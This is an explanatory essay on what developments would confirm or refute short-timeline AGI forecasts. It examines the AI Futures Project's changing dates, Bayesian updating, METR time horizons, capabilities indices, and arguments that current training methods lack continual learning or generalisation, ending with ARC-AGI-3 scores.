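# What developments would refute a short-timeline forecast of artificial general intelligence

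## What a short-timeline forecast claims, and what could count against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Estimates of its arrival run from next year to the next century. A short-timeline forecast gives AGI a high probability within ten years, and the versions easiest to refute put its arrival in 2027 or 2028. It matters what evidence would show such forecasts to be wrong, because people who hold them draw large conclusions from them. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced models, largely because of the date it forecasts.

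### The milestones

AGI is a loosely defined term, and some of the forecasters who work most closely with it have largely stopped using it. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead uses a series of narrower milestones in its simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025).

An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The main difference between these milestones is research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An outsider could in principle check this last milestone, because the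 AI Futures Project says such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This milestone is more demanding than AGI, which requires only the level of a skilled human.

Evidence about one milestone may not bear on another. If a company let its programmers go because its models wrote all its software, that would be strong evidence of an automated coder. It would not show whether the models could choose good experiments, and it would show even less about whether they could do the work of a lawyer or an architect. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the simulation's builders, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would follow an automated coder within three years, which leaves 40% for a longer wait. A model could also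 miss one milestone and still reach another. For example, a model that reads diagrams badly would fall short of top-expert-dominating AI but might still automate AI research, where vision matters less. The AI Futures Project describes its own step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

Some timelines forecast something other than AI capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, lists other events people may be timing, such as the first large effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. An economy that still looked ordinary at the end of 2028 would be strong evidence against a forecast of economic upheaval by that year, but much weaker evidence against a forecast that some laboratory will have AGI by then, because a new system takes time to spread.

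### How an observation moves a forecast

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates, including "never". For the automated coder, Lifland's distribution in December 2025 had a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Almost anything that could happen in one year is possible under distributions this wide, so almost nothing refutes them outright. Nobody can check them as they would a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days given a 50% chance of rain, because AGI arrives at most once.

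An observation can shift the odds between two views. The size of the shift depends on how much likelier the observation is under one view than under the other.

Take someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Suppose that a year from now the best models still cannot carry a week-long office assignment through to the end without help. The forecaster judges that such a disappointing year has a probability of 0.2 if AGI is going to arrive on time, and 0.7 if it is not. Now imagine 100 futures. AGI arrives by the deadline in 50 of them, and 10 of those contain the disappointing year. It fails to arrive in the other 50, and 35 of those contain it. Once the year has happened, 45 futures remain, and AGI arrives on time in 10 of them:

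(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 10/45 ≈ 22%

The forecast has lost more than half its probability but has not been refuted. Another observation of the same strength would lower it to about 7.5% if it were independent of the first, but observations in this field seldom are. A more confident forecaster would fall from 90% to 72% after the same disappointing year. The year is much weaker evidence against a forecast of AGI within ten years, since models would still have plenty of time to improve. If the probability of such a year is 0.6 when the ten-year forecast is true and 0.7 when it is false, a forecast of 50% falls only to 46%.

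Most disputes are about the 0.2 and the 0.7 rather than the arithmetic. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research before ordinary office work might replace the 0.2 with 0.6 and barely change their forecast. That may be reasonable, but it is much more convincing if they wrote down the 0.6 before the year began.

Evidence can shorten timelines by the same route. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution was a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They moved their expected date for a superhuman AI researcher earlier, to 2027. That move should be discounted somewhat, because the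 4% was the chance of the speed-up itself and the new evidence was only an estimate of it. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure of 1.3 or 3. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely METR was to report a number like this if the real speed-up were small, and that chance is probably well above 4%.

Each year that passes without AGI also counts against a short-timeline forecast. Suppose two forecasters each give AGI a 60% chance, but one spreads it evenly over 2027 and 2028, at 30% a year, and the other over the ten years from 2027 to 2036, at 6% a year. If 2027 ends without AGI, each forecaster removes that year's share and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 100%. The two-year forecast falls to 0.30/0.70, or 43%, and the ten-year forecast falls to 0.54/0.94, or 57%.

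| No AGI by the end of | 2027–2028 forecast | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (start) | 60% | 60% |
| 2027 | 43% | 57% |
| 2028 | 0% | 55% |
| 2031 | 0% | 43% |

Five years without AGI would count against the ten-year forecast as much as one such year would count against the 2027–2028 forecast. Real forecasts spread their probability less evenly, and each year also brings other evidence. A year that ended without AGI but with an automated coder at work in a leading company would probably raise both probabilities. Still, the passage of time alone will settle a 2027–2028 forecast by the end of 2028, and it will do little to refute a forecast with a long tail. If no automated coder had appeared by mid-2032, half the probability in Lifland's December 2025 distribution would be ruled out, and four-fifths of the rest would still fall before 2085.

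### How a forecast escapes testing

These calculations need a forecast with a fixed meaning, a fixed date and evidence that others can examine. Many forecasts lack at least one of these.

Vague definitions are the biggest obstacle to refuting a forecast. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics about two milestones. Their median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better than people without any help, and 2116 for the point at which machines could take over every job. The two descriptions are close in meaning, but the dates are 69 years apart. A forecaster who leaves "AGI" undefined has roughly that much leeway to claim success or deny failure. A criterion such as the ability to do 95% of remote jobs leaves much less, though people could still disagree about whether a system *could* do a job that nobody has yet given it.

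A forecast is also hard to refute if its date keeps moving. Between April and December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its modelled date for full coding automation back by three to five years, and by November 2026 its members had moved their dates earlier again. Forecasters should revise as evidence comes in, but a forecast of "within ten years" that is renewed every January can never fail. Scoring a forecaster therefore means keeping the old forecasts and asking what prompted each change. The AI Futures Project attributed its 2025 shift more to repairs in its own modelling than to events in the world, so the shift was hardly a response to a failed test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has made a forecast that is easier to test. By the project's account, he has given human-level AGI a 50% chance by 2028 ever since 2001.

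A condition can also make a forecast harder to refute. Lifland and colleagues expect their superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition is fair, because what engineers can build and what companies will allow are different questions. A slowdown is also a real possibility. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to slow its work. But if 2028 ends without AGI after one company has paused for a few months, a defender can blame the pause. To prevent this, the forecaster has to specify beforehand what counts as substantial and how far the date may slip as a result. A three-month delay might excuse a forecast for the end of 2028 that came true in the spring of 2029, but not one that was still unfulfilled in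 2032, and it would make almost no difference to a ten-year forecast.

Private evidence is harder to assess. In December 2025, Kokotajlo mentioned "private info" that pointed towards somewhat shorter timelines. METR's estimate for Anthropic has a similar problem, since the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors). Outsiders can consider how reliable the source of such a report has been, but they can't examine the evidence and judge for themselves how likely it would be if the forecast were wrong.

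### Time horizons and capabilities indices

AGI can't be measured before it exists, so much of the argument relies on measurements of current models, two of which come up often.

A time horizon expresses an AI's ability as a length of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on tasks that ranged from picking out the shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips (8 hours). They gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor, and recorded how often each agent succeeded. To each agent's results they fitted a curve:

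p = σ(β(log h − log t))

p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The S-shaped logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and the agent's 80% horizon is five times shorter, a typical ratio among the models Kwa and colleagues tested. The agent then has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task.

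The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The margins of error are also wide. METR's January 2026 revision put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a newer round of measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving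 rapidly*, includes far longer and more open-ended tasks.

A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to 100%, and it can't distinguish between models that all score close to zero. Capabilities indices address this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one scale to many benchmarks. In their formula, a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope particular to that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores from models that have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how far apart the two are in difficulty, so a later model that has taken only harder benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as earlier models.

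Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scores about 142 on the index. It scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, so the mock AIME's difficulty is below 142 and FrontierMath's is above it. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scores 8% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's data. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience, so only differences and slopes are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

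Ho and colleagues concede that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks and that mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the top end. Anyone who proposes a change in slope as a test should therefore specify which index they mean.

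Neither scale includes a threshold for AGI. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an automated coder would require an 80% horizon of one month or one hundred years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly criticized readers in 2025 for treating METR's trend line as a forecast of AGI in five years. These measurements can, however, test the rate of progress that a forecast assumes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a later post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent figure at 3.5 months. Over two years, the faster pace multiplies the horizon by about 116 and the slower one by about 11. If the doubling time returned to seven months now, a 116-fold gain expected by the end of 2028 would not arrive until the end of 2030. That delay would remove most of the support for a 2027–2028 forecast built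 on the trend, but it would have little effect on a ten-year forecast.

### Where the positions part

The same post lists three possibilities that are a reasonable starting point for understanding the disagreement: AI can saturate the METR and Epoch measures without becoming AGI, the recent pace of progress is temporary, or the trend is on course for AGI.

People who think AGI is close, including the AI Futures Project, take the trend seriously and expect it to steepen as AI contributes to AI research. Others think present methods lack something essential, so scores can keep rising while general competence lags behind. Two candidates are the ability to keep learning after training and the ability to learn from little data. Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, also considers these the most plausible limits. Still others accept that AI could automate much or even most AI research but deny that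 general intelligence would quickly follow, because experiments would still take computing power and time, and skill at AI research may not carry over to other human activities.

The positions conflict most directly over how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter than METR's trend implies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even the two models at the top of the ECI missed the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. Someone who thinks AGI is close can reply that performance on real work lags the benchmarks by only a year or so, but a lag of that size would count against a 2027–2028 forecast far more than against a ten-year one.

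The positions also differ on whether scaling, meaning the use of more computing power both in training and while a model works on a problem, will keep producing gains at the recent rate. Another difference is whether AI that speeds up AI research will make each further advance come sooner, or whether the gains will shrink as ideas get harder to find and experiments have to wait for chips. A long, deliberate pause by companies or governments would push the date back on any of these views and make it harder to find out which was right.

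## The case that AGI is close

The case for AGI by about 2028 is that the methods behind recent AI progress are still working and measured capabilities are rising steeply. AI has also begun to do AI research, which could make capabilities rise faster still, and nobody has identified a barrier that would clearly stop this progress in the next few years. The AI Futures Project has turned this argument into dated forecasts. Others who argue along these lines include Benjamin Todd, who tracks AI forecasts, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

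### The argument

In a March 2025 article, Todd predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training models on more data with more computing power, rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, letting them spend longer on each problem, and giving them the tools and supporting software to finish multi-step jobs. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that all four had kept working and that several of the numbers in the 2025 article had been too low. Progress could continue if one of the four failed, but they all depend on more chips and more money, so a shortage of either would hurt all four.

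Steep trends also appear outside time horizons and capabilities indices. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that mathematics had advanced more in October than in the previous decade. Mother Jones reported that later in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. Christiano asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit (2026), he conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing much more in automating it. The comparison is most convincing for the parts of AI research where a computer can check results quickly, and weaker where testing a new idea requires a large training run that takes weeks.

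METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers' labour must be much larger than twofold. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, so AI has to multiply that labour several times over to double the pace of progress. On simple assumptions Cotra gets a factor of four to nine, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next.

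Christiano accepts that progress will slow eventually, but he sees no evidence that it will do so in the next four years and thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely. METR reported no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

A forecast of AGI by 2027 or 2028 depends heavily on the automation of research, because today's models would have to reach general ability in about two years, whereas a ten-year forecast mostly needs progress to continue. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a forecast of the slower kind in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He put the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He based those dates mainly on the trend in time horizons. He thinks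 a speed-up from automated research might bring AGI earlier, and considers it one of the biggest gaps in anyone's understanding.

Christiano's own forecast concerns superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, which is more extreme than AGI. He sees a one in three chance that such a system could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If none exists by November 2027, that will be the outcome he considered twice as likely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil, who debated him, put it at about 20%.

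### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published forecasts often enough to show how the argument has changed with new evidence. The table gives the dates by which its two longest-serving forecasters thought there was a 50% chance of reaching a milestone. The milestone is the automated coder unless otherwise noted.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
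| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder, slightly more demanding) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might surpass people. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The year 2027 was the single most likely one in the group's forecast. The date by which the probability reached 50% was later, because the forecast had a long tail of late dates. The group added a note explaining this in November 2025, after many readers had taken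 2027 for its central estimate.

The forecast moved to later dates the following month, with a new model. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo said events were moving "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

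By April 2026 the group was moving back toward shorter timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, after METR revised its method and new models stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Readers can check the new doubling times against METR's data, but the lower requirement was Kokotajlo's personal judgement.

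The August update tried to reduce the reliance on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. The one they trust most uses uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially, which gives a simple formula:

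months until an automated coder = d × log₂((U\* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that today's uplift is 2, that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20, and that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Nobody has measured today's uplift well. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, taken from a METR study, is 1.04, which would push the date back to spring 2030. The doubling time is also uncertain. One estimate compares the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool with an average from a later survey, so some of the apparent growth may come from asking different people.

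The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the group extended that relationship to the revenue it expects a company with an automated coder to have. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and the group's revenue figure for the automated coder milestone is a guess.

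The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland, for example, looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing inputs for the full one. The forecasters' distributions also differed much more at the late end than in their central dates. Kokotajlo put the chance of an automated coder by April 2030 at 90%, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

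### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The six methods they used gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The simplest argument concerns research taste. The forecasters assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, and estimate when its taste will reach the level a superhuman AI researcher needs. They get July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. This result would hold even if AI's contribution to research stopped growing. It depends most on how good the taste of current models is, which is hard to measure. In August the group cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5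 matched expert humans, but only on tasks where the answer could be checked. Those tasks require a different skill from choosing a research direction that proves useful a year later.

Two methods extend trends that Anthropic has reported about itself. If the labour uplift that its staff report keeps growing exponentially, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2028. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would have a limited effect on the trend, but one that grew with each new model would make the trend too steep. The second method extends the shares of research tasks that Anthropic has published for each level of automation, which gives late 2027. It assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, although companies presumably automate the easiest work first.

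Another calculation starts from the capabilities index. To explain the recent acceleration, each additional point on the index must have raised uplift by a larger factor than the point before. The forecasters extend the growth of that factor in a straight line and get December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI made no meaningful contribution a year ago. The method extrapolates a change in a rate of change from about a year of data, so a small error in the early figures could move the date a long way.

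They also consulted a toy model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year and a superhuman AI researcher therefore arrives sometime in 2027. The model applies only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better software leads to still better software fast enough to sustain explosive progress without more chips. That possibility is one of the main points in dispute, so the model shows how quickly AI would advance if the optimists about research automation were right, but it isn't evidence that they are.

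Finally, the group ran its full simulation and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the figure it inferred from METR's report. Half of those runs reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because in most of the runs that reached 1.7 by November, the speed-up had been growing more sharply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. The calculation treats METR's very uncertain estimate as exact and relies on the runs that were least likely in the simulation.

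Most of these methods depend on data from a single company. Mother Jones noted that in November OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. The forecasters' agreement with Cotra is weaker evidence than it might be, because Cotra's argument starts from the same METR report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of that argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

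### A result the model had almost ruled out

In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 below 4%. A good model will be surprised by a one-in-25 event now and then. METR's estimate may also be too high. But the result should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure in August that the model was roughly right, and believed that if it was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. If the speed-up is real, confidence in the model should fall to

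(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 35%

This is a particular problem for the February 2027 result. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure corrects the model's inputs but not its structure, which may be what failed.

The model was wrong about the speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, the quantity that had led the group to lengthen its timelines in December 2025. As late as August, the group judged that AI's uplift to software research was well behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and further behind than most of the other measures it tracked. Twelve weeks later, it judged that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures are not identical, and AI improved in those weeks, but a swing that large suggests the forecasters knew little about how much AI was already helping, which makes any date they calculate from it uncertain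 too.

The model had predicted too little acceleration, so its error does not favour the sceptics. But it does show that the dates can be wrong by more than the stated uncertainty allows. An error of a year or two decides whether a 2027–2028 forecast comes true, but would matter little to a ten-year forecast.

### Revising in both directions

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later once and earlier three times. A reader commenting on its December 2025 update asked whether anyone could test the new model before an automated coder appeared or 2031 ended, and suggested that each forecaster give dates for smaller milestones. The worry is reasonable for any forecast whose date keeps moving.

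Good forecasters nevertheless move their dates in both directions. Forecasters who expect to hold an earlier date in three months should adopt it today, so their future revisions should be as likely to move the date earlier as later. It would be much more suspicious if the group had only ever moved its dates later as the deadline approached.

A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked how volatile the group's estimates are. There is a limit to how much a forecast should swing. Take the probability of a fixed event, such as an automated coder by the end of 2028. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is settled. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the total is 0.25. If someone moves from 50% to 25%, back to 50% and then up to 75%, the squares already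 add up to 0.19. A forecaster who regularly exceeds the limit is overreacting to news. The group keeps dated versions of its distributions online, so anyone could run this test, though one series of forecasts can't prove much because the limit is only an average.

Mowshowitz makes the opposite criticism, that the group reacted too slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal acceleration for months, and in his view forecasters should not have needed METR to confirm it. Three successive moves towards earlier dates are only weak evidence for this criticism, because even if each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time.

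The reasons for the changes matter more than their direction. METR's measurements prompted most of the April revision and were the biggest single reason for the November one, and outsiders can at least argue about that evidence. The December 2025 change came largely from rebuilding the model. In August the group acknowledged a more serious problem. Its members had never settled whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and some had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. They now forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. The newer forecasts are therefore clearer, but the older ones can't be scored because their meaning was never fixed.

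On balance, the revisions look like honest updates by people who started with too little information. The November forecast is easier to refute than the earlier ones because its dates are close.

### What would lengthen their timelines

The holders of this view have described several developments that would move them to later dates, though rarely with a number or a deadline.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said that if nobody at the AI companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to expect none by then. Such agreement would count heavily against a 2027–2028 forecast and only slightly against a ten-year one. But it is unlikely, because the companies employ many researchers with different views, some of whom have reasons to be optimistic, and a few will probably keep predicting early success whatever happens. A large fall in the share of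 researchers predicting it would be more informative.

Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August forecast, suggested that poor judgement and unreliable behaviour in AI models might become the main obstacle to automated coding. If judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could grow more slowly. By the formula above, a doubling time of ten months instead of five would move Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder from May 2028 to early 2030. That would refute a 2027–2028 forecast but leave most of a ten-year forecast intact. Lifland mentioned data as another possible constraint, especially if companies can't fully rely on AI-generated data, but did not specify what sign of a shortage would change the forecast.

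Kokotajlo has given two more usable markers. In August he reasoned that if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. A measured drop in pace would therefore imply a later date. He has also said that AI which keeps learning after training will probably come shortly before AGI, and early in 2026 he guessed that the problem of building it might be mostly solved by January 2029 or 2030. If the problem were still unsolved at the end of 2028, he would have to conclude either that AGI was further away or that it did not need this ability. If it were still unsolved in the mid-2030s, that would weaken a ten-year forecast too.

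Alexander's list is the broadest. AI progress might slow near the top of the human range, where there is less data to learn from. Written notes might not make up for AI's inability to keep learning. Or a shortage of computing power, which Alexander expects around 2028, might slow progress more than he thinks. That slowdown would come too late to refute a forecast for 2027, but it would be among the most damaging developments for a ten-year forecast, which depends on steady progress into the 2030s.

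Cotra's argument implies a test, although Cotra does not present it as one. If Anthropic were still improving its models at only about twice the old rate in late 2027, the acceleration would not be compounding, which would rule out the route to superintelligence within a year. This would weaken the AI Futures Project's forecast less, because its extrapolation of research taste reaches 2027 at a constant pace. It would barely affect a ten-year forecast.

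Christiano has made a prediction that could fail in the same way. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects much faster gains in capability within the next year or two, as AI automates AI research. If capabilities were rising no faster at the end of 2028 than they are now, that prediction would be wrong, and much of the reason for expecting superintelligence so soon would be gone. But neither BetaKit's accounts of his forecast nor Patel's summary includes any observation that Christiano says would make him lengthen his timeline.

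Lifland and colleagues likewise attach caveats to the methods in their November summary without naming a result that would make them give up on 2027, but their dates can still be tested. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and none has deliberately slowed down, all six methods will have missed, most by a year or more. Even Mowshowitz, who is less confident than the group, would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by then. A 2027–2028 forecast would then have failed. A ten-year forecast would have about eight years left, but it would be weakened by more than the loss of two years alone would imply, because the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow in later years.

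## The case that present methods lack something essential

Christiano, Kokotajlo and others who expect AGI soon see no barrier that would clearly stop progress in the next few years. Several well-known researchers think they have found one, though they disagree about what it is. Each argues that general intelligence needs a certain ability that today's training doesn't produce and that more of the same training won't produce either.

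Companies make a language model by training it to predict an enormous quantity of text, then rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. They then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and every customer uses a copy of the same frozen model. If general intelligence depends on something outside this procedure, a larger run will produce a model with more knowledge and more trained skills but the same gap. Benchmark scores could still rise steeply, because companies train hardest on the abilities that are easiest to measure. Longer time horizons are therefore only weak evidence against the view that present methods lack something essential.

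If present methods lack something essential, someone has to invent it, and nobody can predict when by extrapolating a trend. This is a serious problem for a 2027–2028 forecast, which leaves about two years to find the idea and make it work at scale, and a smaller one for a ten-year forecast. Some people who accept much of this criticism still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems in April 2026. By October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

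In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). The survey predates almost all the results described below. A respondent could also have answered "very unlikely" while expecting a new approach to succeed within a few years. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, argued that the "age of scaling" was ending and that 2026 would begin another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

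### Learning unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet, who designs tests of general intelligence, argues that people confuse skill with intelligence. With enough training examples, a model can become good at almost any task, but its score reflects the examples rather than an ability to learn. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of data, "has plateaued on true generalization". The technical report from his foundation's competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), likewise concluded that the best models could reason only within the limits of their knowledge.

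In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out how each game works, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The best models scored below 1%, and Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

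The rise came within six months. The first three scores below come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last two come from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them.

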